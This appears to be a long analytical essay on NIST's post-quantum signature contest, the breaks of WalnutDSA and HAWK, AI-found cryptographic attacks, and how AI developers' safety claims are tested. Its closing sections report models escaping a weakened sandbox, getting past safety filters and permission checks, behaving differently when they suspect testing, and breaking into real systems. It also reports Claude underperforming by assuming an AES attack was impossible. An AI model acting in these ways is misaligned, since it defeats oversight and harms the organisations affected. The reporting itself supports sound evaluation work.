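In 2018 Beullens and Blackburn described three attacks on the redesigned scheme in *Practical attacks against the Walnut digital signature scheme*. (Ward Beullens broke Rainbow four years later.) The first attack, adapted from the 2017 one, took about five minutes. The second secret braid did not stop it, but its forgeries were still far too long to pass the length limit.

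Another attack exploited the step that turns a document into a braid. The results fell into a much smaller space than the designers had intended, so an attacker could find two documents that share every valid signature in about 68 minutes. A signature on one document then also works for the other, which counts as a forgery under the security definition. These forgeries were the same length as genuine signatures.

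The third attack did the most damage because it reversed E-Multiplication itself. Braids that use only the first few strings form smaller groups nested inside the full one, and E-Multiplication preserves much of this nesting, so the researchers could solve the problem in several easy steps instead of one hard one. By their formula, the most demanding step took about 33,000 runs of E-Multiplication at the 128-bit level, where an attack should have needed roughly 2^128 operations. They could forge a signature or compute a working substitute for the private key in under a second at that level, and in 39 seconds at the 256-bit level. The forgeries were short enough for the software submitted to NIST to accept them.

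Beullens and Blackburn called the submitted parameters "totally insecure". They attributed some of the poor design choices to "a lack of understanding of the algebraic structure of E-Multiplication" and argued that nobody could credibly base cryptography on the operation until researchers understood it better.

### The designers' reply

SecureRF's reply was reasonable on its own terms. Anshel and colleagues pointed out that the work required by all three attacks grows exponentially with the scheme's parameters, so modest increases can make the attacks impractical. They proposed ten strings instead of eight and a much larger set of numbers for the tables. Beullens and Blackburn had suggested nearly the same sizes, and according to SecureRF's page of replies to its critics (2019), they confirmed that changing the parameters would block their attack. SecureRF also changed how it generated cloaking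 elements, and estimated that the attack would then need about 2^142 operations at the 128-bit level.

Beullens and Blackburn measured the price on a desktop computer:

| | Original, 128-bit | Revised, 128-bit | Original, 256-bit | Revised, 256-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key (bytes) | 83 | 780 | 128 | 1,552 |
| Average signature (bytes) | 713 | 1,308 | 1,296 | 2,409 |
| Signing (milliseconds) | 39.5 | 59.2 | 155.2 | 223.1 |
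| Verification (milliseconds) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

At the 128-bit level, the key and signature together grew from 796 bytes to 2,088, so WalnutDSA no longer had the smallest total in the contest. Beullens and Blackburn expected the larger numbers to be awkward for the tiny processors the scheme was meant for. Anshel and colleagues answered that the keys were still much shorter than those of most rival signature schemes. They measured only a 43% slowdown in verification and said the scheme still ran efficiently on every small device they had tested.

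Two more attacks followed, and *The Cracking of WalnutDSA* (Escribano Pablos, González Vasco and colleagues, 2019) reviews the whole series. Kotov, Menshov and Ushakov found a way to remove the cloaking elements from a collection of signatures. It succeeded 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the version, and worked about as often at the 256-bit level as at the 128-bit level. Under certain conditions, the attacker could then compute a substitute private key, whose signatures were the same length as genuine ones. Merz and Petit showed how to find the part of a signature that encodes the message and replace it with another message.

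SecureRF answered both by hiding more cloaking elements at unknown places in the signature. It calculated that each hidden element would multiply the attacker's work by about 3.6 million, so six would be enough for the 128-bit level. The company also complained that Kotov and his co-authors had not estimated how much work their attack required, and said their program ran far slower than the earlier attacks.

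NIST left WalnutDSA off its round-two list in January 2019 and named it among the broken submissions. In May, Anshel, Atkins and colleagues (2019) published another paper, with parameters meant to block all four groups' attacks.

Other teams also changed their parameters after attacks and stayed in the contest, as the designers could fairly object, but WalnutDSA's original error was far bigger. UOV had lost about 15 bits of security, whereas WalnutDSA's 128-bit version lost around 100. Some of SNOVA's original parameter sets had survived, but neither of WalnutDSA's did. WalnutDSA's final version may well resist all the published attacks, but the scheme was out of the contest by then, and few researchers had any reason to look for new ones.

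### A statement every team could make

Teams commonly claimed, as WalnutDSA's did, that known attacks would fail. NIST's 2016 call required every package to include "an analysis of the algorithm with respect to known attacks". Since NIST accepted only complete packages, all 69 must have contained one. NIST did not require teams to declare that the attacks failed, but a team that assigned its scheme to a security category was in effect claiming that every known attack needed at least as much computation as that category demanded.

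The analysis can't have helped anyone pick out the sound schemes, because the half that were broken had included it too. A reader who learned in 2018 that a candidate came with an argument that it resisted all known attacks had no reason to change their estimate of its chances of holding up, which in hindsight were about even.

Designers can nearly always make this claim because they keep changing a scheme until every attack they know of fails, and don't submit it if they can't. WalnutDSA's designers added a length limit and a second secret braid after the 2017 attack, bigger tables after the attacks by Beullens and Blackburn, and hidden cloaking elements after the next two. Each revision dealt with the latest published attacks, but for the first revision, that was little evidence that the scheme would resist the next attack. Designers of machine-learning defences have the same problem when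 they test only against attacks they already know.

The requirement was still useful because it gave attackers a starting point and probably discouraged some hopeless entries, though nobody can count entries that were never submitted. The analyses must also have varied in quality, so a careful reader may have learned something from how thorough each one was. Nobody seems to have checked whether the safer schemes had more thorough analyses. Bernstein notes that it would be easy to start by counting the pages of security analysis in each package, or how often the designers used the word "conservative".

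### Three ways to be wrong

A claim of resistance can fail because the designers misjudged how much computation a known attack would take. For EMBLEM, the narrowest break in Bernstein's count, the standard attacks on lattice schemes needed slightly less computation than the contest's minimum. WalnutDSA fell further short, even without counting the faster attacks on it. Beullens and Blackburn calculated that a standard collision search, which uses none of the special structure of braids, could reverse E-Multiplication in not much more than 2^100 steps at the 128-bit level.

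This kind of error is the easiest to catch, because a second team can repeat the calculation or run the attack on a small version. Bernstein and Tung Chou built a program, CryptAttackTester, that predicts how much computation an attack should take and compares the prediction with what happens on small problems. The first release covered attacks on AES-128 and Classic McEliece.

In other cases the designers were right that their scheme resisted an attack as published, but someone then adapted the attack. The first of the 2018 attacks on WalnutDSA adapted the 2017 attack. Similarly, researchers already knew of algebraic attacks on the problem underlying the four rank-based schemes, and in 2020 a team improved those attacks enough to break all four. To guard against this, designers would need to ask how a capable attacker could change an attack after seeing the defence. They are badly placed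 to answer, since they have usually already tried every change they could think of.

Sometimes the attack is new. Bellare, Davis and Günther broke BIG QUAKE and Round2 by exploiting how the schemes derived several hash functions from a single one, without solving the hard problem underneath either. Their attacks took no longer than ordinary decryption. An analysis of known attacks on the hard problem, however careful, would not have revealed this flaw.

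SIKE is usually put in this group too, but the case is less clear. In 2021 its supporters published a "Case for SIKE" that advertised "a decade unscathed", and Microsoft offered $50,000 for solving small challenge versions. After the 2022 attack, some cryptographers said there had been no warning. Bernstein disagreed on his blog, cr.yp.to (2023), noting that Tanja Lange had told a large audience in 2018 not to use SIKE yet. He had also written in 2021 that recent attacks using SIKE's extra published points had ruled out many possible parameter choices. Those attacks did not break the parameters SIKE used, so its designers could truthfully say that it resisted every known attack. But researchers were already making progress in exploiting the extra points, which the 2022 attack used to break SIKE, and the phrase "a decade unscathed" did not reflect that progress.

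These kinds of failure overlap, and WalnutDSA arguably suffered all three within about a year. The kind of failure matters little to users, though. Bernstein writes that "SIKE was never secure", even in the years when nobody could show how to break it. Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, and anyone who recorded that traffic could have broken the SIKE layer three years later. Users' data stayed safe only because the experiment also encrypted it with an older elliptic-curve scheme.

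### Should a family's record count against a new member?

By 2017 a sceptic could have doubted WalnutDSA without examining its own analysis, because other braid schemes had done badly. Bernstein makes this kind of argument about public-key encryption in general, citing the "terrible track record" of systems whose designers present non-commutativity as a security improvement. He gives three examples. Versions of the classic Diffie-Hellman key exchange that use matrices are no safer than ordinary ones. HK17, a contest entry built on octonions (eight-part numbers for which both the order and the grouping of multiplications matter), was broken by an attack that took about 2^16 simple computations. Because SIKE lacked a commutative structure, it had to publish the extra points that attackers later used to break it.

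Bernstein suggests that non-commutativity may even make a scheme less safe if the added complication merely hides attacks. But he then asks how much he has biased his readers by using the phrase "terrible track record" at all. A list of failures isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. That requires a list of every scheme in the family, including any that survived, and someone has to decide which schemes belong to the family.

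That decision matters a great deal. Before the contest, researchers had published serious attacks on all three of the braid schemes described above: the 1999 scheme, the one by Ko and colleagues, and the Algebraic Eraser. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With three failures out of three, it gives an 80% chance that the next braid scheme will fail, compared with 48% for the contest as a whole. The three schemes were hardly independent, so 80% is very rough, but it would have correctly suggested that the next one would probably fail.

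Judging a scheme by its family can also go badly wrong. Researchers have broken DAGS, RLCE-KEM, both halves of LEDAcrypt and the four rank-based schemes, all of which relied on error-correcting codes. Classic McEliece relies on them too, so someone using this reasoning would have marked it down, though it has perhaps the strongest record of all. In his 2023 paper Bernstein accepts that such extrapolation can steer users away from secure systems as well as insecure ones. He proposes testing it by writing down a rule for extrapolating, applying it to a set of schemes, and counting the failures some years later. Apparently nobody has done this, and Bernstein estimates on his blog that there have been approximately zero papers so far on measuring cryptographic risk.

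Until someone does, it seems sensible to count a family's failures against a new scheme only when the scheme depends on the part that failed. SIKE's failure, for instance, is fairly weak evidence against SQIsign, which doesn't publish the extra points that the attack on SIKE used. WalnutDSA, however, took E-Multiplication directly from the Algebraic Eraser. Its designers said with good reason that the attacks on the Eraser did not carry over. But those attacks were also evidence that outsiders kept finding structure in these schemes that the designers had missed, and outsiders did so again with WalnutDSA.

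NIST accepted all complete submissions and let outsiders attack them, so it did not have to decide how much weight to give the record of attacks on related schemes. Outsiders broke WalnutDSA in less than a year. An agency that could test only a few of the schemes it received would have to rely much more on that record.

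## What changed when AI systems began finding the attacks?

A handful of specialists broke WalnutDSA, and for most of the contest's history a candidate's survival depended on whether such people found time to attack it. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that one of its models had found. HAWK is a signature scheme that had reached round three two months earlier.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

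HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. It starts with a highly structured lattice and hides it behind a transformation. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains that the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to recognise two lattices as the same shape seen in different ways. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

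Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together on the attack, with access to mathematical software and published papers. The employee in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy considered the decisive idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in fees for running the model.

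HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a challenge. Experts thought recovering its key would take about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer, and Anthropic published code that carries it out. Against full-size keys the attack would still take far too long to run, but it counts as a break under the contest's definition because it roughly halves their effective length. HAWK would need keys twice as large to be as secure as its designers had claimed.

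Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July, posting to NIST's mailing list at the same time. The designers then withdrew HAWK. One of them, Léo Ducas, a mathematician at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken and that people could still use it securely. But a secure version would be too inefficient to compete with other schemes. The team had knowingly taken a risk to make the scheme as efficient as possible, and Ducas concedes that "we went one step too far". Bernstein had suggested, without direct evidence, that designers may gain speed by adding structure that attackers can exploit. Ducas says much the same about HAWK, though it is only one case.

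### How much of it was the AI?

Ducas is impressed by the model but thinks it had a lot of help. He says three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked on one of them with Ludo Pulles, believes in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. Leiden University says a person reached similar results later the same week. Ducas says the last step is often easier because "you know where you want to go", so that person's result is less impressive if they already knew of the model's attack.

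HAWK's designers have some reason to understate the model's contribution, and Anthropic, which sells such models, has some reason to overstate it, but their accounts are consistent. The techniques needed for the attack were already public, and experts were close to finding it. Still, HAWK had been open to attack for almost three years when someone who didn't specialise in lattices supervised a successful attack in 60 hours.

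This makes a serious attempt at an attack much easier to arrange. For example, someone could try to break the 18 schemes that NIST dropped in 2019 and that Bernstein counted as still unbroken. At the price of the attack on HAWK, one attempt on each would cost about $1.8 million. Most might fail, and some would surely need more than 60 hours, but a government or a large company could easily afford the attempts.

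### A proof with a gap

Another claim about HAWK had failed in June, for an unrelated reason. In the usual security definition for signatures, a referee generates the keys honestly. Some newer definitions let the attacker supply the public key, because a dishonest signer might pick a strange key, sign a contract, and later show that the same signature also fits a different contract. Cryptographers call these extra requirements BUFF, for "Beyond UnForgeability Features".

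HAWK's specification cited a 2024 analysis by Aulbach and colleagues for its claim that the scheme met the BUFF properties "as is". Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, showed that it did not. HAWK's checking program accepted almost any public key it could decode. Dao found degenerate keys for which an all-zero signature passes the check on practically every message, and used them to defeat three of the BUFF properties. These keys don't help anyone forge a signature under an honest user's key.

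Dao traced the failures to the 2024 proofs. One of them left out a case, and three steps relied on the unstated assumption that the attacker's key was generated honestly. A stricter check on public keys would reject the weak ones, though Dao doesn't claim that this restores every BUFF property. The mistaken proofs had been in print for about two years, during which NIST advanced HAWK twice. Experts evidently lacked time to check each other's proofs even before AI systems began to produce new ones.

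### Three days in China

China has its own contest for new cryptographic standards, called NGCC. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports 104 public findings in the first three days of review in September 2026. Reviewers using AI scanned the candidates' code and found bugs on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second.

The total of 104 overstates the damage, because programmers can fix a bug without changing the design. Bernstein left bugs out of his count of breaks for NIST's contest. The five broken designs are more serious. In NIST's contest, attacks on HK17, Lepton and McNie appeared within weeks, which seemed quick in 2017. AI may not be the main reason for the faster pace, since researchers had spent the years in between learning how to attack such schemes. Ivezic also connects the AI-assisted sweep with the bugs, not with the five breaks. But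 any agency that runs a contest now has to be ready for a hundred reports in its first week.

### A faster attack that nobody could run

HAWK was only a candidate, but on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about the kind of mathematics behind standards already in use. An internal research version of Claude had found the results. One paper gives a new quantum attack on structured lattice problems, including versions of the learning-with-errors problem that protects Kyber. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standardised forms of Kyber and Dilithium, both rely on such structure. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm.

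The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows relatively slowly as the problem gets larger. If a method takes 2^*n* steps for a problem of size *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If a method takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, the same doubling raises the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. Mathematicians call this slower growth quasi-polynomial, and before these papers no known quantum attack on these problems came close to it.

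The full formula is less alarming for the standards. A structured lattice consists of several blocks, each of size *n*. If *k* is the number of blocks, the attack takes roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

steps, where poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in *k*. The cost therefore grows slowly with the size of the blocks but very fast with their number. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so they grow in the direction that is expensive for the attacker.

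Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several members of the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. Even NIST's highest security category requires far fewer, so the attack does not come close to breaking either standard. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

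Experts were less sure what the attack meant for the future. Before the paper was out, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he expected the attack to be impractical. Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026) reproduces a caution he added after seeing the paper, that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the overhead of extra blocks. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break.

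CIRG also mentions an attack on structured lattices that needs no quantum computer and runs in slightly less than exponential time. Researchers based it on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Theorists had built a large body of work on that conjecture, so AI systems have begun to overturn general assumptions about which problems are hard, as well as break individual schemes.

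The reviewers still advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. They suggested choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes from different mathematical families. They also urged NIST, which had chosen Kyber partly for its speed, to standardise more varied designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

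### What a failed attack is worth

The other three papers contain results that support lattice cryptography. Anthropic also said it had found no improved attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the slower and more cautious choice, which FrodoKEM uses. CIRG counts this as "meaningful evidence" that the mainstream unstructured schemes are secure.

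Before AI systems began finding attacks, the evidence for a hardness assumption was mostly that human experts had failed for years to refute it. That record is now weaker evidence, because it shows only how a scheme holds up against human attackers. The estimate that a scheme under serious attack still had a 13% to 20% risk of failing after the early rounds has the same limitation. No comparable figure exists for AI models, and one measured this year would probably be out of date by next year.

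Older schemes still have some of their advantage, however. Mythos Preview also attacked AES-128, which experts have studied for 25 years. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer. The model sped up the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, which is modest by the standards of cryptography. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so it is useless in practice. The model did far better against LEA, a cipher for small devices that has had less attention. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds took 2^86 steps, while the new one finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic argues that many ciphers in use have received too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that models will soon find.

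The AES work also shows that an AI system's failure to find an attack can mean little. At first Claude would not work on the problem because it assumed progress was impossible. One early run ended with Claude reporting that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try, so they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions and soon had new ideas for attacking six rounds. Over the next few days the researcher told it several times not to switch to an easier target or settle for easy results, and it found the seven-round attack. If the researcher had stopped after the early runs, someone could have truthfully reported that a leading AI model had tried to improve on the known attacks and failed.

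CIRG asks AI laboratories to report which attacks they attempted, which systems held up, and how much work went into each attempt. These reports would fill a long-standing gap in the contest's evidence. Researchers publish attacks that work and seldom publish those that fail, so an unbroken scheme may have survived a hundred serious attempts or none. Anthropic's July post, for example, lists the ciphers and hash functions on which the model made progress, including some with gains of less than tenfold, but does not list the failures. A laboratory can keep a complete record of what its models tried, which few human researchers have done. The AES story suggests that this record should include the instructions as well as the computing time.

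Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She says confidence must rest "not on the absence of attacks" but on how well systems withstand scrutiny. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field.

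### Checking takes longer than finding

If models can produce attacks in days, someone has to check which ones work. How long this takes depends mostly on whether anyone can run them.

| Target | Best earlier attack | With Mythos Preview | How Anthropic checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | about 2^64 steps | about 2^38 steps | ran the attack |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 steps and 2^98 pairs of messages | under an hour and under 2^30 messages | ran the attack |
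| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | needs 2^105 chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster | two researchers, nearly a month |

A researcher can check the attacks on HAWK-256 and LEA by picking a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so the researchers had to follow the argument on paper. Claude found the attack in a week. Two people then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right, and the team spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to judge it and write the paper. Specialists would have been quicker, but there are few of them. Anthropic predicts that human checking will soon hold back academic cryptography, as it already does in software security, where models find bugs faster than people can confirm and fix them.

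Proof-checking software can do part of the work. Anthropic published its lattice proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody has to look for the kind of gap that Dao found in the HAWK proofs. Someone must still check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Martin reports that only AI models had made this comparison when the papers came out. Reading a few definitions closely is much less work than checking a long proof, but it takes an expert, because a small error in a definition can make a strong claim trivial.

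NIST's contest is fairly well prepared for attacks found by AI. HAWK's designers had published a challenge instance, as NIST encourages, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word for the attack. NIST could also give priority to reports that come with a program anyone can run or a proof a computer can check. Some real attacks would then have to wait, including any that work only at sizes too large to test. But without a rule like this, a few people with AI models could submit more plausible attacks than the field has time to read, and many of them would be wrong.

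### Weaknesses the finders kept secret

The contest can afford complete openness because hardly anyone relies on a candidate. Publishing the attack on HAWK endangered nobody.

In December 2026 the same openness became a problem for systems in use. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, disclosed in a joint statement with two other federal offices that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The government judged that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum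 Encryption Threat*).

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies had informed the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

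The companies announced plans to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies' hurry is perhaps the best available clue to how seriously they take the findings, though they may also want to set an example.

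Keeping the attack methods secret is easy to justify, because replacing the cryptography in banks, hospitals and phones takes years, and a published method would help attackers long before most users could switch. Users also don't need the details to follow the government's advice, since the recommended replacement is the same whatever the weakness is. But the companies and the government haven't named any affected standard, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that they haven't revealed whether the findings break anything or only weaken some assumptions. Without this information, people speculated online, and some rumours claimed that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Organisations that can't replace everything at once also can't tell which systems to replace first.

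The companies' reassurance may well be true, and the government agrees with it, but no independent cryptographer can test it the way Beullens and Blackburn tested SecureRF's claims. The companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards should hinder criminals, but they may also deprive independent researchers of the best tools for checking what the companies found.

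Findings are hard to keep secret even for a short time before publication. During the two weeks between Anthropic's briefing of the CIRG reviewers and the release of the lattice papers, false claims spread that RSA had been broken. The cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, who had also been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. A hash is supposed to reveal nothing about the original text, but Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash.

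Goldwasser accepts caution in disclosing a finding that threatens deployed systems but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports her argument and also suggests that secrecy may not protect users for long.

Secrecy also makes it harder to give CIRG what it asked for. A full list of the systems that resisted attack would help people decide what to rely on, but readers could guess from the omissions which systems had not resisted. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish one such result when they reported that NIST's post-quantum standards had resisted attack. They may have to withhold some of the others while the vulnerable systems are still in use.

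## What do AI developers claim about safety, and who tests it now?

Outsiders can't check what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported about weak cryptography, and they have similar trouble checking what developers report about their own models. With each major release, a developer publishes a system card, a document of up to a few hundred pages that describes how the developer tested the model and why it considers the release acceptable. Most of the safety claims in these documents are of four kinds: the model lacks a dangerous ability, a safeguard prevents misuse, the model rarely behaves in some unwanted way, or the overall risk is low.

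### Four kinds of claim

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's judgement. However, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. The graders estimated that matching the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier.

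Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of such documents, agrees with the judgement but asks what score would have reversed it. The claim apparently has no published break condition (a result, stated in advance, that would refute it), though every candidate in NIST's contest had one.

In the February 2026 system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but could not rule this out. It therefore applied the safeguards that the threshold requires, and so avoided having to defend a claim that the model fell short of it. In the same document, OpenAI did claim that the model fell short of "High" for AI self-improvement.

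Any claim that a model lacks an ability depends on how hard the testers tried to bring it out. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the safety research organisation FAR.AI of its July conference, gives an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI. GPT-5.5 was far better in use than its predecessor, but scored 82% on a cybersecurity test to the older model's 79%, because the older model had thought for longer before answering. The newest models keep improving as they get more time to think, so a test that gives them little time can make a dangerous model look harmless.

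Claims about safeguards matter most when a developer admits that the underlying model is dangerous. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), this protection allows the company to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in June, when *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a model "made safe for general use". Its safeguards passed queries on risky topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure shows that the safeguards seldom inconvenience ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how often they stop an attacker.

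Anthropic makes a more testable claim in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic repeats the claim in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Like the security claims made for NIST's candidates, this is a claim of resistance to known attacks, and how far it can be trusted depends on how thorough the search for attacks was.

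Other claims concern how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, when used by its own staff, worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which still allows up to 100 cases per million. The sandbox and staff-use rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic had given the model an easy opportunity in the sandbox. Both may also be too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such suspicion influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in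 43% of its behavioural audits.

Anthropic also rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card first gave this risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document. By September it rated the risk as "low rather than very low", because Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It kept the low rating for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic evidently revises its rating when the evidence gets worse. But no single experiment could show that "low" is wrong, so a critic has to challenge the argument behind it.

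### Safety cases

A company that wants to run a nuclear plant or an oil platform may have to submit a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The company starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests, calculations or experience. Critics can then point to the exact step they reject.

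Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, follows this pattern. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports this second claim with four arguments:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
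- When it deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour, the results suggested that accidental misalignment of this kind is somewhat unlikely.
- The training these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment tests on these models suggest that it is unlikely.

None of the four arguments is enough on its own to support "very unlikely". Together they can support it only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably came partly from similar alignment tests, so a flaw in those tests would weaken two of the arguments at once, much as one paper broke all four rank-based candidates. The report does list relevant limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

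Anthropic's seventh claim, that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, is the hardest to support with evidence. A safety case, like BIG QUAKE, can fail because of a danger its authors left out.

In October three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

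### Testing by the developer

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Developers have good reasons to test their own models, because they can test a model without its safeguards, examine its internal workings, and search the records of everything it has done. But they also judge the results against thresholds they wrote and largely decide what to publish. Laws in California and the European Union now impose some obligations, and Anthropic has a formal framework for meeting them. Still, the public version of its August risk report has parts removed.

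The investigation of the break-ins shows that a developer can miss a serious incident in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth. Staff discovered the omission in August because they were collecting material to share with METR, an outside organization that had not yet examined anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

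People without special access can only assess the published evidence. MCNAIR did so for the claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and pointed to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Anyone with a laptop could repeat the attack on Rainbow, but an outsider can't easily repeat a test that requires dozens of expert volunteers and a model without its safeguards.

### Invited evaluators

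METR evaluated four of Anthropic's models before release between June and November 2026, each time under conditions it had agreed with the company, and its access varied. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of other information. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR got scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible.

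The tasks are becoming too easy. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. NIST's thresholds avoid this problem because searching for an AES-128 key stays equally hard however good the attackers become.

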